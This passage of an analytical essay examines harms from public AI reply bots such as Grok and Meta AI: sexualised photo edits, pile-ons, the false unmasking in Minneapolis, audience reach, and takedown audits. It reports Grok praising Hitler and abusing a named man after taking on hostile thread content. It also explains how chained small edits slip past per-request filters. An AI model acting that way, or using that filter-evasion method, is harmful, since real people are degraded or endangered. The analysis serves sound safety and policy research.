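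How much harm this adds is uncertain. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Clare McGlynn and others, based on interviews with 75 people, which found that image-based sexual abuse can cause isolation and social rupture as well as immediate distress. Those effects plausibly depend on whether people the target knows have seen the picture. But the interviews took place before reply bots could edit photos, and nobody appears to have compared people who found a fake in their own thread with people whose fakes circulated privately.

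A notification also lets a target on X report the post within minutes, whereas someone whose classmates share a fake in a private group may not hear about it for months. This helps only if X acts on the report. Fontana and colleagues describe a 2024 audit in which researchers reported some images as non-consensual nudity and others for breach of copyright. X promptly removed the images reported for copyright but had removed none of the others after three weeks. The copyright route may work if the target took the original photo, but not if a friend did. X may have become faster at removing non-consensual nudity since May 2026, when the removal rule in the TAKE IT DOWN Act took effect.

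### How a hostile thread can shape the answer

A model can't answer "Is this true?" without reading the post the user is asking about. The system therefore has to give it other people's words, and the model may pick up their opinions and tone along with the facts. People can also plant text in a thread hoping the model will follow it as an instruction, a technique security researchers call prompt injection.

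Grok's posts of July 8, 2025 are the best-known case of a reply bot adopting hostile material. A few days earlier, Musk had promised that an update would "significantly" improve Grok's answers, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* reports that it also suggested people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online. One of the accounts Grok attacked, apparently a fake, used the surname Steinberg and had posted cruelly about children who died in floods in Texas.

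Grok also abused real people by name. When users asked, it wrote violent sexual fantasies about Will Stancil, a lawyer and political commentator in Minneapolis, and gave advice on breaking into his home. Turkey restricted access to Grok after it insulted President Erdoğan.

According to PolitiFact's timeline, Grok described its earlier posts as "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration" at about 6 p.m. in New York that evening, and about an hour later its account announced that xAI was removing them. The announcement, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), also said that xAI had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". The public account then stopped posting, although people could still use Grok privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist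 content*. Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

xAI gave a fuller explanation at the end of the week. In the statement, which KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes, the company traced the problem to "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot". For 16 hours, outdated code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. xAI blamed instructions that told Grok to reply "just like a human" and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The company said it had removed the code and restructured the system, and it also changed the instructions it publishes for Grok.

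Musk blamed users' requests, while xAI blamed content already in the threads. Both probably contributed, since Grok's posts about Stancil answered direct requests. Grok's explanation, that an earlier model was responsible, conflicts with xAI's and deserves little weight, because chatbots can't reliably explain why they produced an answer.

xAI also said the fault was independent of the language model. That may be true in the sense that the company had not changed the model, and it would explain why the private chat stayed open. But an instruction to match the tone of a thread leads to praise for Hitler only if the model is willing to write it. A model with firmer training might have given a rude answer without the Nazism.

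Migliarini and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in Grok's replies from March to early October 2025. They ran an automatic detector for toxic language over the replies, and three people reviewed the 366 it flagged, or 0.09% of the total. Grok's toxic replies tended to follow a user's swearing or instruction to play a character. In one case, a user swore at Grok while asking why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water, and Grok gave a scientific explanation full of obscenities.

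The detector classed none of the replies as threats or as attacks on people's identity, even though the period includes July 8. The team collected only about 150 conversations every six hours that month, so its sample would contain about 400 from the 16 hours of the fault. X had also deleted some of the offensive posts, and a detector that catches slurs can miss an insinuation about surnames. Migliarini and colleagues call their rate a lower bound, and for the worst kinds of abuse the true rate is probably much higher. Their examples show Grok copying the tone of the person who asked, but the main evidence that other people's posts can change Grok's answers is still xAI's own statement.

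Developers can test before launch whether hostile threads make the bot abusive by putting the same question under a friendly thread and a hostile one. If the bot is abusive only in the hostile thread, it is handling context badly. Developers can then instruct it to discuss other people's posts without imitating their style.

### A bot as the judge of a quarrel

Many people who tag a bot in an argument want it to decide who is right. Migliarini and colleagues found that users often called on Grok as an "authoritative arbiter" in polarised disputes on subjects such as Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine and vaccine safety. In one thread, a user asked which of three Nigerian politicians was the most competent and credible. Grok chose Peter Obi, and another user then wrote that anyone who could not appreciate this was an enemy of the nation.

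When someone in an argument asks Grok a question in the thread, the opponent and everyone else there can read the answer, which seems impartial. But the person asking chose the wording, and can ask for a verdict on the opponent ("Is she lying?") instead of on her claim ("Is this figure right?"). If Grok wrongly answers that she is lying, she has to defend herself in public against an account that many readers may think is neutral. Readers do not always defer to the bot, though, and its replies attract fewer likes and answers than people's replies do.

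The same apparent neutrality may protect people who correct false claims. In Caramancion's comparison, between six and nine of every ten human corrections drew an attack on each of five topics, including vaccines and election denial, but readers attacked nobody who called on Grok. The sample included only 50 Grok corrections, so the true attack rate for such corrections may not be zero, but it is probably below about 7%.

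Part of the gap may come from how Caramancion defined a correction, which included replies that only asked Grok whether a claim was true. A question doesn't make a claim, so it gives an angry reader less to attack than a statement that somebody is wrong. A fairer test would compare these replies with replies that ask the same question without tagging a bot.

The study also counted only attacks on the person making the correction, so its results would not show whether readers mocked the person Grok had corrected. Calling on a bot may therefore protect the critic while doing nothing for the person criticised, or even making things worse for them.

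### Abuse that builds up over several edits

A filter that checks one request at a time will miss many abusive edits, because a request can look harmless without the photo. Some users in Fontana and colleagues' sample attached a second picture, of a costume, and asked Grok to dress the person in the first picture in it, so the words alone would not reveal what the costume was.

A series of small edits can also get past a filter that would block one large edit. Suppose the filter scores how sexualised a picture is from 0 to 10 and blocks any edit that raises the score by more than 2 points. A user who raises it by 1.5 points four times passes every check, and the final picture is 6 points above the original. If the filter compared each result with the original photo, it would block the second edit, which brings the total increase to 3 points.

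These edits can come from different people, as when two strangers in turn altered the student's photo from a bar. A filter that checked only the second stranger's request, or only his past behaviour, would have had no information about the original photo.

It is unclear how common such chains are. Most of the abusive conversations that Fontana and colleagues confirmed involved several types of edit. But one long request can contain several types, and conversations in their full dataset average only about three posts, so this does not show how many edits followed one another. In one of their examples, a user dissatisfied with Grok's last picture came back to ask for a more sexual pose.

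A conversation-level check judges the whole exchange instead of the latest message. For an image edit, it would have to read:

- the post under which the user tagged the bot, including its photo and caption
- the request and any picture the user attached to it
- earlier requests and results in the same chain, whoever made them, back to the original photo
- the finished picture, before the bot publishes it

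The platform would then judge whether the resulting picture sexualises or degrades a real person. Someone could still avoid this check by saving the latest picture and starting again in a new thread, so the platform would also need to recognise copies of pictures and repeated attempts against the same person.

The AI model that Fontana and colleagues used raised many false alarms even though it read whole conversations. Used as a filter, it would have wrongly blocked about 1,100 of some 48,500 other pictures, or one in 43. That seems acceptable, especially as some of the wrongly blocked pictures were presumably borderline. The three people who labelled the test set also disagreed with one another, partly because some of the earlier images were missing. This is another reason to check a picture while the whole thread is still available.

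The platform could have a separate filter read the whole thread and show the answering model only the post and the request. This would limit the influence of hostile bystanders on the model.

### What targets can do on Threads and X

If the checks fail, targets have to rely on the controls the platform gives them. Most of these controls change only what the target sees.

Meta began testing a Grok-like bot on Threads, its rival to X, on May 12, 2026. Meta announced in an update to *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that people could mention @meta.ai in posts and replies. The test started in Argentina, Malaysia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Singapore. Social Media Today reported that only users with public accounts could summon the bot and that it answered only in text. Unlike Grok, it therefore can't post edited photos, but it could still insult someone or take sides against them.

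People elsewhere could see the account too, and many soon found they could not block it. "Users cannot block Meta AI" became the top trend on Threads, with more than a million posts, according to Engadget's *Threads users are pissed they can't block Meta's new AI chatbot*. Some users tried reporting the account for spam, which normally ends with an offer to block, but that did not work. A Meta spokesperson said people could mute the bot, hide its replies or mark its posts as "Not interested".

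Engadget's *All Threads users can now DM Meta AI* reported that the public test was still running on July 27 and that users still could not block the account. Сизов (2026) reported in *Користувачі Threads тепер можуть спілкуватися з Meta AI у своїх особистих повідомленнях* that Meta was reviewing feedback before making the bot more widely available. No later expansion of the test is known.

| Control | Grok on X | Meta AI on Threads | What it does not prevent |
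|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking the bot | A target who tried it in January said it did not work | Not available in late July | Other people summoning the bot |
| Muting the bot | Available | Available | Everyone else seeing its replies |
| Hiding a reply | Available, but readers can still open hidden replies | Available under one's own posts | Replies under other people's posts |
| Keeping photos from the bot | Making the account private keeps them from strangers | The bot posts no pictures so far | Use of copies that somebody has saved |

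Muting can leave a target worse off, because their followers can still read an insult that the target no longer sees. Gadget Review's *Meta’s Unblockable AI Bot Sparks User Revolt on Threads* notes that Meta's alternatives to blocking do not stop the bot from responding to a person's posts. Hiding a reply is more useful because it affects what other readers see, but the target has to find the reply first, and some of their contacts may read it before then.

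Targets can also block the person who made the request. On X, blocking has offered less protection since late 2024, when X began letting blocked users view the public posts of people who had blocked them. A blocked user can still copy a photo and post it from their own account with a request to Grok. A setting that stopped Grok from editing a particular photo would deter people who act on impulse, but others could get around it in the same way unless X also recognised copies.

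One argument against letting people block a reply bot completely is that someone who spreads a false rumour could block it to stop readers from asking for a fact-check under the post. A narrower control would avoid this. People could opt out of having the bot edit their photos or comment on them, but it could still check factual claims they make in public.

### Asking the same question in a private side chat

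Meta is also testing a private "side chat" for WhatsApp groups. Someone in the group taps the Meta AI icon and gets an answer that draws on the group's discussion but is visible only to that person, according to Engadget's *Hey @meta.ai is that true?*. In July, Meta brought its assistant to private messages on Threads worldwide. It said users had wanted context without sharing their conversations publicly, The Next Web (2026) reported.

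A side chat keeps some of the risks of a reply bot. The model still reads other people's words, so a heated group could skew its answer, and the other members may not know that someone has asked an AI about their messages. But the bot does not post its answer in the group or notify the person the answer is about. A member who wants to use the answer to humiliate someone has to post it in the group under their own name.

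## Pile-ons: many people, one target

A pile-on happens when many people act against one target within a short time, whether or not they coordinate. With a reply bot, a person can join one by posting a single sentence under the target's photo. Anyone who can read a public thread can usually add to it, so one abusive request to the bot may be followed by dozens more.

A pile-on differs from three other patterns that can look similar from outside:

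| Pattern | People acting | Defining feature | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-on | Many | Separate acts against one target within a short time | Dozens of strangers each ask Grok to alter the neighbour's photo |
| Virality | As few as one | One item reaches many viewers | Half a million people see one altered photo of the neighbour |
| Coordinated harassment | Several or many | A shared plan | Members of a group chat agree to flood the neighbour's replies |
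| Persistent individual abuse | One | The same person keeps doing it, to one target or several | One user asks for a new edit every day |

One event can fit several rows. A planned campaign is also a pile-on if many people take part at once, and a viral picture can start a pile-on. But the remedies differ. Suspending an account may end persistent abuse by one person, but in a pile-on of 200 people it removes only one participant.

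### Why the harm belongs to the total

If one stranger asks Grok to give someone a clown's nose in a picture, the target can shrug it off. If 200 strangers make similar requests in one evening, the target needs more than an hour and a half just to look at each picture, report it and block the account, at 30 seconds apiece. It is also much harder to dismiss 200 hostile strangers as cranks than to dismiss one. No single requester causes this harm, so a moderator who judges each request separately will underestimate it even if every judgment is correct.

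Clare McGlynn's interviews about image-based sexual abuse suggest why the number of people involved might matter. Fontana and colleagues note that the interviews revealed a sense of existential threat as well as damage to people's relationships. Someone who has lost trust in others is presumably worse off if more of them took part. But the interviews concerned sexual images, and they don't show how much 200 edits adding a clown's nose would hurt someone.

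Alice Marwick, a communication researcher at the University of North Carolina, came closer to that question in a 2021 study of harassment by crowds. She interviewed 28 people who had been harassed online. One, an Asian American musician Marwick calls Elise, had criticised a restaurant's marketing as racist. Elise received hundreds of attacks over several days, many calling her the racist. She said she was seriously depressed that week and needed about another week before she felt all right leaving the house or checking her email. She now mostly avoids writing about racism or politics.

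Several of the others played down what had happened before describing how badly it had affected them. They seemed embarrassed to be hurt by strangers' messages, perhaps because each message looked trivial on its own.

### People who join because they think they are right

In Marwick's account, a pile-on starts when someone accuses the target of breaking a moral rule that the accuser's community cares about. An amplifier, usually an account or forum with a large following, then spreads the accusation. Members of the amplifier's audience send the target insults or threats, which lets them punish the offence and show one another that they share the rule. The target often goes quiet, and the community becomes more confident in its values.

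The amplifier doesn't have to send abuse or ask anyone to attack. Nieman Lab, summarising the research for journalists, says that amplifiers sometimes gather the crowd without realising it, and that the speed and volume of the messages do the most damage.

Pile-ons are a problem for moderators who look for one person harassing another. One interviewee, Adrienne, said that Twitter's staff might recognise 50 hostile messages from one account as harassment. In her experience, though, one person would post a single criticism and 50 followers would each send one message.

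Marwick's study is better evidence of how pile-ons feel and unfold than of what their participants think. She tried to recruit people who had harassed others, but none came forward, so she inferred their motives from their targets, from the messages and from interviews with nine people who worked on safety at social platforms. In later interviews she described her model and asked people what they thought of it, which may have encouraged them to agree.

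The model also fits some misuse of Grok much better than the rest. The man who had Grok remove three women's headscarves seems to have thought he was making a moral point. But most people who asked for bikini edits in January were not accusing anyone of anything, and their targets had only posted a photo. A crowd can form around a joke as well as a grievance, and when it forms around a joke, appeals to fairness or evidence would be irrelevant.

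### How onlookers judge one voice in a crowd

Onlookers think less of a person who rebukes someone when many others are doing the same. Takuya Sawaoka and Benoît Monin, psychologists at Stanford, demonstrated this in six studies with 3,377 participants in 2018. Stanford News (2018) reports that people saw individual rebukes as legitimate or even admirable, but felt more sympathy for the offender as the rebukes multiplied.

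The Association for Psychological Science's *How viral outrage can backfire* describes research in which participants read a racist, sexist or unpatriotic post with either two or ten angry replies, then gave their impression of one person who had replied. Participants judged the same commenter more harshly when there were ten replies, and their greater sympathy for the offender accounted for the difference. This extra sympathy remained even when the researchers described the offender as a white supremacist.

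The effect was modest, about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations by Neuroskeptic's estimate in *Bad Mobs of Good People*. If one participant were picked at random from each group, the one who had seen the bigger crowd would judge more harshly about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

It also did not hold for participants whom the researchers asked to write an angry reply themselves. People inside a pile-on may therefore not notice that their own fair comment has become part of something excessive, even though an onlooker sees it at once.

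Sawaoka and Monin followed this up in 2020 with seven studies of 3,406 people. The British Psychological Society reports that as the outrage grew, observers thought it more normal to condemn the offender, but they also found the outrage excessive and felt sorrier for the offender. A growing crowd could therefore attract more participants, as in Granovetter's threshold model, while making others uneasy.

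I expect some of this to carry over to image edits, but not all. The target of an edit has usually done nothing wrong, so onlookers may sympathise from the start, which leaves less room for their sympathy to grow. They also have to see the crowd to react to it. Sawaoka and Monin showed the replies together under one post, whereas somebody scrolling X may come across one silly picture of a woman with no sign that there are 199 others. The person who requested the picture may not know about the others either.

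### Two hundred edits of one photo

Suppose a woman posts a photo of herself finishing a marathon. Over the evening, 200 people each tag Grok once and ask for a mildly demeaning edit. One asks it to give her a pig's snout, another to replace her medal with a doughnut, and a third to make her look as if she is about to be sick. The platform prohibits only nudity, sexualised edits and violence, so it allows every picture, and it would probably be right to allow any one of them on its own.

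The table compares this evening with two others in which the pictures are equally mild. In one, a single person requests all 200 edits. In the other, there is only one edit, but it goes viral.

| What the platform counts | 200 people, one edit each | One person, 200 edits | One edit, 200,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures that break the rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Most requests from any one account | 1 | 200 | 1 |
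| Requests about the woman | 200 | 200 | 1 |
| Different people making them | 200 | 1 | 1 |

The per-image rule flags nothing in any of the three cases. A limit on each account's requests would catch the persistent individual but miss the pile-on. The pile-on shows up in the last row, which the platform can fill in only if it groups requests by target.

If the platform stopped editing a photo once 20 different people had asked for changes to it within a day, 180 of the 200 pictures would never be made, but the woman would still have to deal with the other 20.

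The platform can make a count like this without knowing who the woman is. When people tag a bot under a post, the platform can count the requests attached to that post's photo. It would need image matching to include copies uploaded elsewhere, and it would still miss different photos of the same woman unless it used face recognition, which has its own privacy risks.

The limit would also cause false alarms. Some people post a picture because they want strangers to alter it, and a photo of a president falling asleep in a meeting would pass 20 requests in minutes. A platform could give the woman a button that lifts the limit on her own photo, and might reasonably set a higher limit for politicians. Twenty is arbitrary, and each platform would have to choose its own number based on how many people normally ask for edits of an ordinary user's photo.

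Some real edits fall just inside the rules. Tenbarge reports that WIRED reviewed 500 Grok images from January 6 to 9 and found that in around 5% of them, users had religious or cultural clothing removed from a woman or added to her. Some of these pictures were not sexually explicit. Users also replied to posts by well-known creators who wear a hijab, asking Grok to show the creators' hair or put them in different costumes. Tenbarge doesn't say how many people targeted each creator, so these could have been pile-ons or a few requests each.

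### The false faces and names in Minneapolis

AI-generated material can also direct a crowd at one person. On January 7, 2026, a masked agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good, a 37-year-old woman, in Minneapolis. Within hours, pictures circulated that appeared to show the agent without his mask.

The pictures were fakes based on frames from a bystander's video. Tuquero (2026), in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, found that X users had uploaded images of the agent and asked Grok to remove his mask, and that Grok had invented the hidden part of his face. One user's caption, quoted by the fact-checking site Lead Stories, read, "I asked Grok to remove his mask." Another user posted a version of the picture and asked whether anyone had seen the man.

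Grok therefore certainly made some of the pictures, but it may not have made all of them. Several versions circulated, including one in which the man smiles, and Tuquero could not establish which accounts had posted them first.

None of the versions could have identified him. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told *FACT FOCUS* (Goldin, 2026) that neither AI nor any other technique can accurately reconstruct a face when half of it is covered. A model asked to remove a mask will still produce a sharp, plausible face, which viewers can easily mistake for a photograph.

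People soon attached the name Steve Grove to the picture. Lead Stories found a Facebook post that showed an altered image, gave that name, and urged readers to call the local prosecutor's office, whose phone number it listed, to demand a prosecution. By the next morning, according to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026), people were venting their anger at at least two men named Steve Grove who had nothing to do with the shooting.

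One was Steven Grove, who owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri. *False Identification of ICE Shooter as "Steve Grove" Targets Unrelated Individuals* (Hillis, 2026) describes how he woke to find his Facebook pages full of accusations, and how he and his family received threats. Meta then removed his personal account and quickly rejected his appeal. Hillis links the removal to a wave of reports and harassment. If that is right, the crowd used Facebook's reporting tool, which is meant to protect targets of harassment, against one of them.

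The other was the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*. One post about him read "We will be his nightmare!", and thousands more followed. The newspaper identified the agent as Jonathan Ross on January 8, but people kept accusing it of a cover-up and calling for a boycott. The newspaper called the attacks a coordinated disinformation campaign. None of the reports gives evidence of coordination, and angry people who believed the same false post could have done all of this independently.

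Nobody has established where the name came from. Renée DiResta, a disinformation researcher, told the publisher that people had probably run the fake face through a reverse image search, which returned the wrong name. If so, the face Grok invented led directly to an innocent man. Tuquero's observation that the gun-shop owner resembles the man in the fakes fits that explanation. But Gizmodo suggests that the claim may have started with the publisher, and that people could then have looked up other men called Steve Grove and settled on one who looked about right. In that case, the fake face mostly made an existing rumour more convincing.

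People also made similar mistakes without AI. Goldin describes users who claimed that a man with a Nazi tattoo, filmed outside a restaurant two days before the shooting, was the agent. Others shared photos of a former wrestling presenter as pictures of Good. The crowd would probably have accused somebody innocent anyway, so the marginal risk of Grok's pictures is smaller than everything the two men went through. But the pictures did add some risk, because they gave people a face to search for and compare when the video didn't show one.

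The reply bot itself contributed even less. Anyone could have made the same picture in a private chat and posted it, and the user who wrote the caption about Grok may have done so. Because the bot was public, other people could also watch it "unmask" the agent and ask for their own versions.

This case also shows a limit of counting requests by target. Such a count might have flagged a sudden burst of requests about one frame of video, but it would have missed the abuse of both Steve Groves, because nobody had asked Grok to edit a picture of them and much of the abuse took place on Facebook. A more useful safeguard would have been for Grok to refuse to invent the hidden face of a real person in the news. The block X announced a week later covered revealing clothing, so it did not address this kind of request.

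### Was the wave on X made up of pile-ons?

The abuse recorded after the restrictions looks more like the work of persistent individuals than of crowds gathering around one woman after another. In Fontana and colleagues' sample from February and March, repeat requesters accounted for most of the confirmed sexualised pictures, and the pictures whose targets the researchers could name were spread across many people.

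Allowing for conversations the sample missed, even the two most frequently named women were probably each targeted in only four or five conversations a day. For a world-famous performer that is a small but steady number, and the requests could come from a few obsessive users or from a different stranger every time. Fontana and colleagues did not publish the number of requesters per target, which would show which it was.

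The method would also miss many pile-ons against ordinary people, because the model was told to name only public figures. If 20 people had sexualised the same unknown student in one evening, about three of those conversations would have entered the sample, and in the published figures they would be indistinguishable from conversations about three unconnected private individuals.

Nor can the later sample tell us much about January, because a pile-on depends on passers-by, and the paywall may have kept them out.

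The January counts don't show how common pile-ons were either, because they count pictures rather than targets. The 1.8 million sexualised pictures that The New York Times counted could show 1.8 million women once each, or 9,000 women 200 times each. Reports from the time describe a few individual cases, such as the student whose photo two strangers altered one after the other, but two people are too few to make a pile-on.

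Even a careful search of the existing samples would not help much in finding pile-ons. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample included only about one image in 230, so a pile-on that produced 200 pictures of the same woman would, on average, have contributed fewer than one picture to it. Researchers would have to draw a random sample of the photos people asked Grok to edit, then collect every request about each photo.

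X could settle the question with its records from December 29 to January 14. For every request to edit a picture of a person, it would need to give researchers:

- a code for the original photo, shared by all copies of it, and where possible a code linking different photos of the same person
- a code for the requester, so that researchers could count people without learning their names
- the time of the request, and whether Grok carried it out
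- any sign that the person in the photo had invited edits

Researchers could then use data that includes refused requests and deleted posts to find, for each target, the largest number of different people who made abusive requests in any 24-hour period.

If most of the abusive pictures showed people whom ten or more strangers had targeted in a day, pile-ons were central to the wave, and limits per target would have prevented much of it. Such limits would have done little if most targets had only one or two requesters, because the wave would then have consisted of many separate acts that coincided. I suspect most targets did have only one or two, because people were applying the same joke to whatever photo was in front of them. A minority of women with large followings may still have faced crowds, and they could account for a large share of the pictures.

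## How many people see the output, and what overseers can learn from it

An assessor has to estimate how many people saw the output, and consider who they were, separately from counting how many took part. A pile-on of 200 people can produce 200 pictures that hardly anyone else looks at, while one person's picture can reach hundreds of thousands of strangers.

A picture can reach any of three audiences without reaching the others. The crowd is made up of strangers who happen to come across the output. The target's acquaintances are the relatives, friends, colleagues and classmates the target has to face afterwards. Overseers are the researchers, journalists and regulators who try to find out how much misuse there is.

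| What happens to a fake picture of the neighbour | Crowd | Acquaintances | Overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requester keeps it in a private chat | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| The requester sends it to a group chat of the neighbour's colleagues | Nobody | Many | Nobody, unless someone reports it |
| Grok posts it under the neighbour's photo and nobody shares it | A few people | Probably some | Anyone who samples Grok's replies |
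| An account with a large following shares it | Thousands or more | Perhaps some | Almost certainly some |

Inappropriate material from Grok's public account can "reach millions of users instantly", as Common Sense Media warns, but it very rarely does. Like this one, warnings about public AI tools tend to focus on the size of the audience.

### Most public replies have a tiny audience

In Bobek and colleagues' sample from spring 2025, the median Grok reply had 44 impressions and no likes, reposts or answers. In the autumn sample, the median was 20 views. Most of the requests were inside existing threads, where casual readers are less likely to notice them. The median request also came 5.2 hours after the thread began, when many readers had presumably moved on. Bobek and colleagues suggest that Grok may work more like a private resource for the person asking than a public intervention.

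That median describes ordinary use, because only 0.4% of the requests were harassment and most of the material was text. A sexualised picture may attract far more viewers than an answer about a surname's origin. But one person can account for several of the 44 impressions, and one of the viewers is usually the requester.

Migliarini and colleagues compared Grok's replies with human replies in the same threads, leaving out the post that started each thread because it usually gets far more attention than the rest. Human replies averaged 54.5 likes and 4.5 answers, and Grok's averaged 38.8 likes and 2.6 answers. Some threads are much busier than others, so the team also fitted a model to compare posts within the same thread. In that comparison, Grok's replies got 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer answers.

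They explain the gap by saying that Grok's neutral tone and lack of a social identity give people little to respond to. If so, the gap may not carry over to abuse, since a degrading picture of a real person isn't neutral. Quotes may already be an exception. People quoted Grok's posts 0.68 times on average and human replies 0.55 times, although the margins of error overlap. Quoting a post shows it to the quoter's own followers, so quotes can spread a picture well beyond the thread.

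The median reply in one study got no likes, while the average in the other was nearly 39. The main reason for the gap is probably that a few replies get enormous numbers of likes. The margin of error on that average implies a standard deviation of about 670 likes, 17 times the average, which can only happen if a small number of replies are far above the rest (a heavy tail). The samples also differ, and Migliarini and colleagues may have picked up more of the busy threads.

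### How a few pictures can get most of the views

The table gives invented figures for 1,000 sexualised pictures. The largest figure is about the size of the audience for the picture in which Grok removed three women's headscarves.

| Number of pictures | Views of each | Total views | Share of all views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 40 | 36,000 | 3.6% |
| 90 | 1,000 | 90,000 | 8.9% |
| 9 | 20,000 | 180,000 | 17.9% |
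| 1 | 700,000 | 700,000 | 69.6% |

The median picture has 40 views, but together the pictures have just over a million. A researcher who drew 100 of them at random would have a 90% chance of missing the most popular one. If they missed it and scaled up from their sample, they would on average estimate a total of about 300,000 views, less than a third of the real figure.

A heavy tail in views also affects which safeguards help. If the platform stopped showing each picture once it had 1,000 views, total views would fall by 86%, but 990 of the 1,000 pictures would have the same audience as before. Limits on virality can therefore greatly reduce how often users see abusive material without helping most of the people it targets.

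Real posts are at least this unequal. In *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016) traced about a billion cases in which someone introduced a link to a news story, video, picture or petition on Twitter between July 2011 and June 2012. On average, 1.3 people posted the link, including the person who introduced it. About one link in 4,000 was posted by at least 100 people, and about one in 100,000 by at least 1,000.

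They also wanted to know whether popular items spread from one big account or through long chains of people. For this they defined structural virality, the average number of steps between any two people who posted the same item:

ν(T) = Σ d(i, j) / (n(n − 1))

Here T is the tree of who got the item from whom, n is the number of people in it, and d(i, j) is the number of steps between people i and j. The sum covers every ordered pair of different people. If 100 people repost a picture directly from one account, the picture's structural virality is 1.98. If the original poster and those 100 people instead form a single chain, each reposting from the person before, it is 34.

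Popular pictures on Twitter mostly spread directly from big accounts. Even pictures with at least 10,000 reposts had a median structural virality below 3, and a picture's popularity was almost unrelated to its structural virality. Petitions, which probably had fewer big accounts promoting them, scored between 7 and 8.

If X still works this way, an abusive picture's reach depends heavily on whether somebody with a large following shares it, and may depend much less on the picture itself. In simulations by Goel and colleagues, every item was equally likely to be passed on, but a few still spread very widely because they happened to reach very well-connected people. A moderator therefore could not reliably tell which picture will go viral by looking at it.

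The data are old, though, and they measure reposts instead of views. X now also recommends posts from accounts that a user doesn't follow, so a picture may reach many people even if no big account shares it. Reach is probably still extremely unequal, but the reason may have changed.

### Why 44 views can be enough

A view count doesn't measure how many of the viewers know the target. If Grok posts a picture under a woman's own photo and one viewer in ten knows her, a picture with 44 viewers has reached four or five acquaintances, perhaps including her manager or her brother. She may reasonably find that worse than 20,000 views by strangers who will never learn her name.

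Some of the harm needs hardly any audience. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research on people who used intimate pictures to blackmail the person shown. A blackmailer only has to threaten to show the picture to one person whose opinion matters to the victim.

*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), a survey across several countries, found that the perpetrators were often current or former partners. This suggests that in many cases the most damaging audience is small and carefully chosen, made up of people who know the target. The survey covers image-based abuse in general and does not establish how many of Grok's requesters know their targets.

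The number of viewers may matter more for a politician or an actress, because strangers' opinions affect their work. For most other people, an assessor would learn more from the number of people targeted and how many of the pictures appeared in the target's own thread than from total views.

### How long copies stay up

Even if few people have seen a picture, more can see it later if it stays online. In the audit mentioned earlier of how X responds to reports, Li and colleagues used AI to make nude pictures of five invented women, and checked with face recognition and reverse image searches that none resembled a real person. They posted each picture ten times, using ten new accounts. They reported 25 of the 50 posts as non-consensual nudity and the other 25 as copyright infringement.

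X removed all 25 pictures that the team had reported for copyright infringement, after an average of 20 hours, and temporarily suspended the five accounts reported for it. It removed none of the pictures reported for non-consensual nudity and took no visible action against the five accounts reported for that, though its own policy was to suspend such accounts immediately and permanently.

Chance can't explain a result of 25 to 0, but the reason for it is less certain. Qiwei Li, who led the study, says in Hindi's *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (2026) that X "responds to legal pressure, not to their own stated policies". That is plausible because US law requires platforms to act on valid copyright complaints. But the copyright reports also included much more information, including a street address and a legal statement, which may have made them more credible.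 The posts also had hashtags for ordinary pornography, which X allows, so moderators may have doubted that the pictures were non-consensual.

Copyright complaints are also a poor remedy for someone who is being harassed, because X passes the complainant's name and address to the user who posted the picture. If Grok's account posted it, the details would presumably go to xAI, but if a stalker reposted it, the stalker would get them.

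The posts in the audit had a median of only 7 views after three weeks, so a picture can stay up even when few people see it. Low reach may even help it stay up, because fewer people see and report it.

Removing one copy often leaves others. In preliminary tests by Li and colleagues, X took down only the reported copy, even when the same account had posted the picture twice. The removal rule in the TAKE IT DOWN Act now gives platforms 48 hours to act on a valid report and also covers identical copies, according to Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*. That should help with exact duplicates, but the software platforms use to recognise known pictures can fail on edited versions, which users can make by typing one sentence to an image tool in the same thread.

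Copies also spread to other sites. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that only 4% of reported addresses across web hosts were gone within 48 hours. For non-commercial material, people most often reported smaller websites, which may be harder to pressure than X. Hindi also quotes Li's objection that under the new law, survivors must still search for the pictures, report them, and start again when they reappear elsewhere.

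X did better with the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample than it did in the audit. By January 15, when the images were between 7 and 17 days old, 72 of the 101 were no longer in public posts, according to figures in Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. But governments and journalists were watching, and platforms treat sexual images of children more seriously than those of adults. Engadget also reported that images remained available at their direct URLs after the posts were gone, so anyone who had saved a link could still share it.

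### What outsiders could count within days

Public posting helped outsiders measure the abuse quickly. Bloomberg Law published Genevieve Oh's 24-hour count on January 7, the day after it ended. By the time The New York Times published its count on January 22, governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had started investigations. Individual complaints might have prompted the investigations anyway, but the early counts made it much harder to dismiss those complaints as isolated cases.

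Outsiders could also link the images to the users who requested them. AI Forensics traced its 20,000 images to about 8,500 users, an average of a little over two each. Nobody could calculate this for private chats without access to the company's records.

Researchers who study private generation usually have to count something other than pictures. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025) identified almost 35,000 downloadable AI models built to imitate particular individuals, with just under 15 million downloads since late 2022. Of the more than 2,000 models they examined closely, 96% targeted women. Download counts don't show how many pictures people made, because someone who downloads a model may never use it or may make thousands of pictures with it.

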